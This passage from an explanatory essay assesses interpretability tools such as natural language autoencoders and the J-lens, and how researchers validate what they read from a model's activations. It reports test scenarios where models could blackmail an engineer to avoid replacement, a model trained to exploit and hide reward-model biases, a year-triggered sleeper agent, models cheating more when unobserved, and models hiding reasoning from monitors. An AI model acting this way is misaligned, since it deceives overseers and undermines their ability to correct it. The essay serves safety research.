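In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the calculator. Attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how features influence an output, supported this account.

Researchers can also intervene on a model by editing a description of its activation. Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. In that description, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house" and the carrots with cheese. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, "rabbit"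 disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one did not change the rhyme. The description therefore captured something that influences the output, but not the whole plan.

### Unspoken beliefs about being tested

The most practically important result concerns safety tests. A model that treats a scenario as a test may behave better than it would in real use, and developers usually notice this only if the model writes that it is being tested. In one test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced, but it declined. Its written reasoning in one transcript never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

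To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. They then used a grader model to check the descriptions for signs that the model took the situation to be an evaluation, and flagged a transcript if at least one of its 50 descriptions showed them. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of the 186 descriptions they also graded by hand.

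By this rule, more than 5 per cent of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives 26 per cent for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1 per cent for ordinary conversations with users. The grader flagged 2 of 50 transcripts sampled from Anthropic's internal coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

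The researchers could not check directly what the model took the situation to be, so they changed things that ought to affect it. Rewriting test questions to sound like real requests lowered the rate or left it the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards a direction associated with being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. The steering result is less independent as evidence than it looks. If the activations still contained the added direction when the NLA read them, the result shows only that the NLA can detect that direction, not that the unsteered model was using it.

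The grader also has to make a fine distinction. It counted "consistent with swebench task format" and "thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness of being evaluated, since both name a benchmark, but not "Indian chemistry exam format", which only describes the kind of question. Recognising where a question comes from is not quite the same as treating the situation as a test of one's conduct, and recognition alone may account for a good deal of the 26 per cent for SWE-bench.

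On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model wrote down. This may be partly because fifty tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But random sampling can't explain why even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written remark did not mention it.

### An audit of a model with a hidden aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions help someone who doesn't know what to look for. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the target, using whatever tools it had. To succeed, the agent had to trace odd behaviors, such as adding chocolate to recipes, to the target's knowledge of those biases.

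Anthropic reports that, without access to the target's training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of audits and agents with other tools in less than 3 per cent. This is a clear improvement, but most audits still failed. The NLA helped agents connect the target's odd habits but did not noticeably help them find more. When agents could search the data from the target's initial training, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

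Two of the researchers' choices probably favoured the NLA. They changed an existing grading rule to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which is fair, but an NLA supplies that kind of evidence. They also placed the NLA at a layer where earlier research had found a relevant feature. An NLA at a later layer named particular biases but not the common idea behind them.

Another difficulty with treating the NLA as an instrument is that its two copies started from the target's weights, so the verbaliser had absorbed the same planted knowledge. It might have recognised a recipe with too much chocolate and supplied the explanation from its own weights. An auditor would find the answer useful either way, but it counts as a reading of the activation only if the activation contained the explanation.

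### The J-lens: words without sentences

In July 2026 another group at Anthropic published a simpler instrument, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Its output is a ranked list of words, which lies between a number and a description.

The logit lens fails where a middle layer stores information in a form that the output matrix can't decode, so the J-lens converts the activation first. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here each entry states how fast one number in the final residual stream changes as one number in the middle layer starts to move. The researchers compute this table for the current token and all later ones, and average it over positions in a thousand texts:

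J = average of ∂(final state at token t′) / ∂(middle state at token t), for t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where h is the activation, norm is the model's final normalisation, W is the output matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

Suppose a stream has two numbers, and the output matrix reads the word "spider" from the second. At a middle layer, the model stores the idea of a spider in the first number, and later layers move it to the second. For an activation of (3, 0.5), the logit lens reads 0.5. An average Jacobian that swaps the two numbers turns the activation into (0.5, 3), so the J-lens reads 3 and ranks "spider" much higher. On any single text, the gradient also reflects how the model is using the idea in that text, so the Jacobian is averaged over many texts to capture a general tendency to say the word, now or later.

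The main test uses sentences such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Completing this one requires the idea of a spider, which appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. The J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the activation's component along "spider" with an equal one along "ant", leaving the rest unchanged, and the model's answer went from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the answer that fits the new idea 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

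Exchanging the intermediate idea took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answer, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model first uses the idea and then computes the answer. This is evidence against the objection that the direction for "ant" may already contain some "six", so that the exchange inserts the answer and not a step towards it. The exchanges did not always work. When the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another across a range of questions, 42 of 48 exchanges of countries worked and none of the 48 exchanges of numbers did.

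They split the activation pattern for a concept into a part made of at most 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder. An NLA's description could therefore explain 70 per cent of an activation's variance and still leave out the part that determines the model's answer.

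Much of the public argument about the J-lens concerned consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues compare their results with global workspace theory, which holds that a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, reports that supporters and critics alike often took this comparison as a claim that Claude is conscious, although the paper takes no position on whether the model experiences anything. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities to the human workspace. Their commentary developed from exchanges with an author of the J-lens paper while the work was still changing. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the website Hugging Face, questions whether the work is new, since Anthropic had already traced hidden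 reasoning and planned rhymes in an earlier model.

The J-lens can output only single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. In roughly the first third of the layers the output is mostly noise, and even in later layers there are some lists that nobody can interpret.

Its most striking safety result can also be read in two ways. In a blackmail test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The removal may have changed how the model interpreted the situation, or it may only have stopped the model from writing "this is a test" and then acting on that remark. About 52 of the unaltered runs never mentioned a test, and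 none of them included a blackmail attempt, though nearly four would have at the altered model's rate. This suggests that the removal did more than suppress the written remark, but the runs that didn't mention a test may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Turning the words back into numbers

A description in words can reveal something researchers didn't think to look for, which none of the numbers in the earlier proposals can do. Researchers have to choose a question before they use a concept profile or a trait direction, and nobody investigating the Russian replies would have thought to ask whether the model took an English speaker for a Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained verbalisers to answer specific questions about an activation. They give more weight to unprompted statements, because rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10 per cent and a verbaliser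 can use hints in the question to make up a plausible answer.

The drawback is that descriptions in words have no scale. There is no measurable distance between "likely a safety test" and "a contrived scenario", and neither is a larger amount of anything. There is also no zero, because a verbaliser trained always to write something will describe a list of random numbers as fluently as a real activation. Deciding whether two instruments agree also requires a judge. Gurnee and colleagues gave an auditing agent J-lens lists for the transcripts from the NLA research and asked it to assess 18 claims about the model's state. On four of the six transcripts, it did about as well as an agent with NLA descriptions. On the Russian one, it found no sign of Russian before the word "vodka". The lists came from a single layer and the answer key came from the NLA findings, so the comparison can't settle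 which instrument was right, though the champagne experiment supports the NLA.

Counting mentions makes arithmetic possible again. The share of transcripts that a grader flags has a zero and a clear definition, but it does not measure a degree of belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a share of 20 per cent does not mean the model thinks it is being tested 20 per cent of the time. The share also depends on how much text the grader sees, even when the model stays the same. If half a per cent of a model's tokens, scattered at random, have a description that the grader would flag, a grader who reads 10 tokens per transcript will flag 5 per cent of transcripts, one who reads 50 will flag 22 per cent, and one who reads 100 will flag 39 per cent.

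The same rule magnifies the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags one description in a thousand will wrongly flag about 5 per cent of transcripts when it reads 50 descriptions from each. If two of 50 coding sessions are flagged, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 per cent, so an evaluation at 6 or 8 per cent may not differ from ordinary use, but one at 26 per cent almost certainly does. The count is good enough to rank conditions that share the same tokens, grader and NLA, which makes it an ordinal measure in Stevens's terms.

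The NLA itself is another source of variation. As it trained on the model with the hidden aim, its descriptions generally mentioned the planted idea more often, even though the target model did not change. Mentions also spiked about halfway through training, which the researchers can't explain. The verbaliser also samples its words from a probability distribution, so it can describe the same activation differently each time.

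The J-lens gives a tidier number. Gurnee and colleagues took the average log-probability that the lens assigns to "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for a hundred unrelated words. This difference needs no grader, and it has a unit because adding 1 to it multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. It fell on all eleven evaluations after they were rewritten to be more realistic, and fell clearly on eight. However, zero is not a meaningful baseline, because ordinary conversations score around 1. A real discussion of novels could also raise the score as easily as the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

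The NLA method and the J-lens agree only loosely. The NLA method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6. In a sample containing all 198, a flagged position had a higher J-lens score than an unflagged one 85 per cent of the time. But because flagged positions are so rare, almost 14,000 unflagged positions across the whole collection would outscore a typical flagged one, so most positions above that score would be ones the NLA method had not flagged.

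Regnault checked thermometers by comparing ones of the same type, which would suit NLAs better than a comparison with a different instrument. Researchers could train two NLAs on the same model from different random starts, have each describe the same activations several times, and count how often a given belief appears. The variation in one NLA's counts would measure sampling noise, and any difference between the two NLAs beyond that noise would show how much the count depends on which NLA is used.

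## Testing a measure against what the model does

If two NLAs trained from different random starts gave the same counts, researchers would know that the count is repeatable, but not whether the model suspects a test when the descriptions mention one. To find that out, they have to compare the readings with evidence that doesn't come from an NLA, most obviously what the model does next.

### Predicting more than the text does

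A reading should predict the model's behaviour on inputs not used to build or adjust the measure. Similarly, Oikarinen and colleagues say that researchers should test descriptions of neurons on data not used to write them. But an accurate prediction has little value if anyone could have made it from the model's visible output, so researchers also need to compare the reading's predictions with those of a classifier that sees only the text.

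Suppose that across many conversations a reading has a correlation of 0.6 with some behaviour. A text classifier has a correlation of 0.7 with the same behaviour, and the reading and the classifier have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The partial correlation is what remains between the reading and the behaviour among conversations with the same classifier score:

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8) / √[(1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.8²)] = 0.04 / 0.43 ≈ 0.09.

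The classifier alone accounts for 49.0 per cent of the variation in behaviour, and adding the reading raises this only to 49.4 per cent. A researcher would need about 900 independent conversations to have a good chance of detecting so small an increase. If the reading were just as accurate but its correlation with the classifier were only 0.3, the partial correlation would be 0.57 and the two together would account for 66 per cent of the variation.

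The result depends on the classifier. If a poor classifier misses information in the text, the internal reading will seem to add it, so the reading should be compared with the best classifier available for the same text. The comparison should also use individual conversations, because averaging them into bins before computing correlations hides most of the variation.

The text a model writes may also become less informative, and so an easier baseline for a measure to beat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes.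 The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. A reading of internal states that adds nothing to the text today might add a good deal once the text contains less, but researchers would have to show this on cases where the text is uninformative.

Barez and colleagues define an equivalent score, explanation utility, for descriptions in words. It is the share of a model's responses that people predict correctly with the explanation, minus the share they predict correctly without it. If the shares are 70 and 62 per cent, the utility is 0.08. People in both groups should see the model's input, because a verbaliser can infer the input and base its explanation on that alone. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this failure to be severe and common. Such experiments are expensive,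 and an explanation that helps an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a doctor checking a medical model.

### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

A measure can predict behaviour without identifying anything the network relies on. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three easily confused properties. A network encodes a quantity if its activations carry any information about it. The quantity is decodable if a particular kind of readout, such as a linear probe, can recover it within a stated error. The network uses the quantity if changing its value changes the output.

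A network can hold information about a quantity even when no readout can estimate that quantity well. Suppose a number M follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the network stores only M². The activation determines the size of M but not its sign. Since M is as likely to be negative as positive, the guess with the smallest average squared error is always zero, which is also the best guess without the activation.

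A probe can also decode a quantity that the model doesn't use. Suppose the activations hold two unrelated numbers, M and Z, and the model answers "yes" exactly when Z is positive. A probe can recover M perfectly, but changing M never changes the answer. In a language model, M might be left over from an earlier calculation and no longer needed.

Amnesic probing tests for use by removing what a probe has found. If w is the probe's direction and h the activation, the researcher replaces h with

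h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w.

For h = (2, 1) and w = (3, 4), removing the component of h along w gives (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6), for which the probe's output is zero. If the model then does worse at a task, the removed information probably contributed to it. But the removal can also damage other concepts that share the direction, and the model may do as well as before because it has another copy of the information elsewhere.

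Someone who only wants to detect a behaviour may not care whether the network uses the information, as long as the information and the behaviour keep occurring together. This correlation is less reliable in unfamiliar situations if nothing in the network connects them.

A probe's failure needs equally careful interpretation. Su and Zhang audited a benchmark in which classifiers judge a drone's intent from short video clips. They tested whether a linear readout of a classifier's internal state could recover how fast the drone was approaching or receding, and the best correlation on new clips was 0.08. But many of the clips were not independent because they came from the same simulated programs. The test could therefore reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, and could not rule out a moderately strong signal.

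The detection limit was checked by adding artificial signals of known strength to the data. The test detected signals aligned with the readout at least as often as predicted, but did not detect signals at right angles to the readout. A detection limit therefore applies only to information in a form that the method is designed to detect.

### Three scores for an intervention

Researchers can test more directly for use by replacing a set of components' activations with reference values, such as their averages. Barez and colleagues define three scores for the result, all based on how strongly the model shows the target behaviour, averaged over many prompts:

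- necessity = 1 − (score with the set replaced) / (normal score)
- sufficiency = (score with everything except the set replaced) / (normal score)
- specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / (sum of |effects| on the target and control behaviours).

Suppose a model scores 0.8 normally, 0.2 with the set replaced and 0.4 with only the set intact. The necessity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75 and the sufficiency is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Specificity is calculated from effects, where an effect is the normal score minus the score with the set replaced. The effect on this behaviour is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the effects on two control behaviours are 0.1 and 0.05, the specificity is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.8.

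A component's necessity and sufficiency can differ widely. If either of two heads can do a task alone, each has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, and these values are reversed if the task requires both heads. A necessity of 0 therefore doesn't show that a component is idle, as the Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 illustrate.

Both scores are ratios, so they make sense only if the behaviour's score has a true zero. Accuracy on a four-choice exam doesn't, because guessing gives 25 per cent. If replacing a set lowers accuracy from 75 to 25 per cent, the formula gives a necessity of 0.67, although accuracy has fallen to chance. Subtracting 25 points from both accuracies first gives a necessity of 1.

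Specificity depends on the choice of control behaviours. Adding ten more controls to the example, each with an effect of 0.06, lowers the specificity from 0.8 to 0.44 without any change in the model. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing necessity and sufficiency with the results for random sets of the same size, and the same comparison could be applied to specificity.

These scores assess components. Researchers can test a measure of components' importance by comparing its readings with the effects of intervening on them. Suppose the measure gives three heads readings of 2, 4 and 6 logits, and their true effects are 1, 2 and 3 logits. The correlation is perfect, but the average error is 2 logits, so the measure ranks the heads correctly but estimates their effects poorly. Predicting the effects of held-out interventions is a stricter test than matching effects already used to fit the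 measure.

### Tests with nothing to find

Repeating a measurement on a network with random weights shows how much of the reading depends on what the original network has learned. The activations of a random network still carry information about the text. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, reports that probes on the residual stream of Pythia-1B were 94 per cent accurate, while probes on a version with random weights were 84 per cent accurate. An accuracy of 84 per cent on this test would therefore not be evidence that the network had learned the concepts in training.

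Heap and colleagues found that interpretability scores often did not distinguish trained networks from random ones. In *SAEBench*, the trained network scored slightly higher on interpretability and clearly higher on most of the tests that use labelled data. The random network scored higher on one test, which measures whether removing the dictionary entries for one concept disturbs only the probe for that concept. The tests were meant for comparing autoencoders on the same network, so a good score may not mean the same thing on different networks.

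Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise the instrument. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised either the dictionary's directions or its pattern of activity.

| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of entries | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising concepts from a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
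| Changing the model's output through entries | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Using a normal autoencoder on a random network tests whether the score depends on the network's training, while using a random autoencoder on a trained network tests whether it depends on the autoencoder's training. The differences in the table are small, so high scores on these three tests can't show that a dictionary has found the network's own features. This doesn't prove that trained dictionaries are meaningless.

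Researchers usually check a probe by shuffling the labels. A flexible probe may be able to learn arbitrary labels, so Barez and colleagues recommend subtracting its accuracy on random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 92 per cent on real labels and 52 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of 40 points, which makes it much better evidence than a probe that scores 95 and 90, with a selectivity of 5. Barez and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a sufficiently complex mapping made even a randomly initialised network appear to carry out an algorithm of the researcher's choice. The shuffling also has to account for groups in the data. Su and Zhang kept clips from the same program together, because treating them as independent would have made chance results look rarer than they are.

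Retraining the instrument with a new random seed on the same network shows how much the reading depends on the instrument, and any disagreement is a fault. Disagreement after retraining the network itself is harder to interpret, because the second network may really work differently. Žliobaitė therefore requires agreement only between procedures meant to measure the same quantity, so a thermometer for surface temperature and one for air temperature may differ.

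### Scores that can't detect a wrong description

Researchers also need to check the scores they use to judge explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such scores by making correct descriptions of neurons worse and recording whether the score fell. In one check they randomly deleted half of a concept's labels, making the description too narrow, and in the other they doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, making it too broad.

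One illustration of the problem uses six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds to pets. The neuron is active on the pictures of the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Share of active pictures that fit it (recall) | Share of fitting pictures that are active (precision) | Overlap divided by union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
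| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" have the same recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same precision, so only the last column singles out "pet" as the right answer. Researchers commonly show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether a description fits them, which amounts to measuring recall alone.

A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 per cent of neurons in every version of both checks. Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, overlap divided by union, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Eleven failed and two were borderline.

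Most failures occurred because concepts are rare. If a neuron is active on one of 10,000 inputs and a description fits that input and one other, the description's accuracy falls only from 100 to 99.99 per cent, but the overlap divided by the union falls from 1 to 0.5.

The choice of inputs can also make a good measure fail. Correlation passed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests when they chose inputs at random, but failed when they took half the inputs from those that activated the neuron most. The project in which GPT-4 described GPT-2's neurons used the second kind of sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why some of those descriptions had very high correlations but did relatively poorly on the F1 score in a later study.

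### Networks with a known answer

Passing such checks is necessary but not sufficient, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, which each stand for one category. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88, compared with 0.70 for the difference in mean activation and 0.67 for recall. These results may not hold for neurons in the middle of a network, because training doesn't push them towards human categories as it does final-layer neurons.

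Networks compiled with Tracr, like Erramilli's "A then B" detector, allow a more complete check because the researcher knows every step of the algorithm. A measure that can't find those steps has failed an easy test and is unlikely to do better on other networks. Success is weaker evidence because a compiled network may store each variable in its own coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream would hide this separation from any method that depends on the coordinates, but it wouldn't make the variables overlap the way features in a trained network may.

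Researchers can also train a model to have a particular behaviour and see whether the measure detects it. Barez and colleagues describe a test on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only when its prompt gives the year as 2024. Researchers found a direction by contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They then compared pairs of inputs, one that would trigger the behaviour and one that would not. The reading along this direction was higher for the triggering input in more than 99 per cent of pairs.

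This success may carry over only partly to other behaviours, because the researchers argue that the trigger changes the activations so much that the two kinds of input would look different along many directions. Training on one sharply defined behaviour with one trigger may produce an unusually obvious signal. A behaviour that arose during ordinary training might have no single trigger, come in degrees, and share most of its components with useful behaviour. Planted behaviours, like Su and Zhang's artificial signals, test a measure only on the kinds of signal that somebody thought to plant.

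The reading may also respond to the extra training. A fairer test would include a copy of the model given the same amount of training to do something harmless when the year is 2024, such as answering in rhyme. If the reading rises for that copy too, it detects triggers in general rather than harmful behaviour. Researchers could also plant the behaviour in several ways, from blatant to subtle, and measure how quickly detection gets worse.

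Researchers can sometimes also test a measure on behaviours that nobody planted. The NLA's account of the Russian replies led researchers to faulty examples in the training data, which independently confirmed the account. But they can't tell from successes found this way how many problems the NLA missed, whereas they can count the misses when the behaviours are planted.

### A network of tested relations

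Some readings are named after something broader than any one behaviour, such as effort or suspicion, so no single prediction or known answer can validate them. Psychologists expect a measure of this kind to agree with other measures of the same thing and to be largely independent of measures of different things.

Suppose a researcher has two internal readings, one for suspicion of being tested and one for the topic of fiction, and a person rates suspicion from the transcripts. If the suspicion reading has a correlation of 0.3 with the person's ratings and 0.7 with the fiction reading, it may measure the topic of fiction instead, or both readings may pick up something else, such as the length of the text. The J-lens score based on "fictional" and "simulation" could have the same problem. Agreement between two instruments is also weaker evidence when they share errors, as an NLA and a judge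 built from the same model might.

Some distinct properties are correlated, so the researcher also needs a theory of which correlations to expect. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of what makes a measurement valid. On the causal account, the thing measured must exist and cause the differences in readings. On the inferential account, a measurement is valid if good evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it. On the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, a concept gets its meaning from a network of relations to other concepts and to things people can observe, so validating a measure means testing whether its readings fit those relations.

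Freiesleben, who writes about tests of language models' abilities, prefers the third account, the network. He thinks the claim that a model possesses "reasoning" as an inner attribute is hard to defend, because interpretability research has so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours. He also thinks the inferential account does little to explain what a score measures. The causal account is more attractive for some internal measures than for benchmarks, because an experimenter can change a head's contribution and see whether the measurement changes too, without needing a theory of the mind. For effort or suspicion, the network seems the better choice.

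A network for suspicion might include the predictions that the reading falls when researchers make a scenario more realistic, stays low in a sincere discussion of novels, rises before the model writes that it is being tested, and changes how the model acts when it believes someone is judging its conduct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the first prediction when they rewrote the evaluations. Each additional prediction that holds rules out some other explanation of the earlier results.

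Denny Borsboom, who developed the causal account, objects that few psychological terms have a network rich enough to define them. Freiesleben replies that this may be a practical problem, because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests but easy to give them to the same model. He would start from established theories of human abilities, while accepting that reasoning may relate differently to a model's other abilities. Another problem with the approach is that when a predicted relation doesn't hold, the measure, the theory or the measure of the related quantity may be wrong, and it can take several more experiments to find out which.

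### When the model suspects a test

All of these comparisons with behaviour assume that the model behaves in the experiment as it would in use. 凤凰网 reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure doesn't measure how often the model believed it was being evaluated or how often suspicion changed the outcome. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

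Evidence on that effect is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told models that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a few days and used a single task designed to tempt models to cheat, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

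In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one, and success moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. A validation study therefore has to consider both whether the model suspects a test and what it thinks the test is about.

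A measure that tracks only whether a model suspects it is being tested can predict cheating in tests but be almost useless in real use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 50 of 100 test runs, and cheats in 5 of those runs and 25 of the others. The measure will predict cheating rather well, since the model cheats in 10 per cent of runs where the reading is high and 50 per cent where it is low. In real use, the model hardly ever suspects a test, so the reading will nearly always be low and will give almost no information about which conversations involve cheating.

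Comparing only runs with the same degree of suspicion would expose the problem, but if the model raises the question in 96 per cent of runs, it doesn't raise it in only 8 out of 200. Suppressing the suspicion inside the model may also change other parts of how it understands the situation. Using real conversations avoids both difficulties, but serious misbehaviour is rare in them and nobody knows beforehand which ones contain it.

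Researchers who measure suspicion internally still need behavioural evidence. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's judge connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent or less for three other recent models. cheema complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

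### When the reading becomes a target

A measure that passes every test can still stop tracking behaviour if developers later train the model to lower the reading. Training will favour any change in the weights that lowers the reading, including changes that leave the behaviour the same. For example, the network might come to hold the same information along a direction that the instrument doesn't read.

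Developers can produce a milder form of the same effect without training on the reading, by making many versions of a model and keeping the one with the best reading. Either way, they would have to compare the measure with behaviour again on the new model before relying on it.
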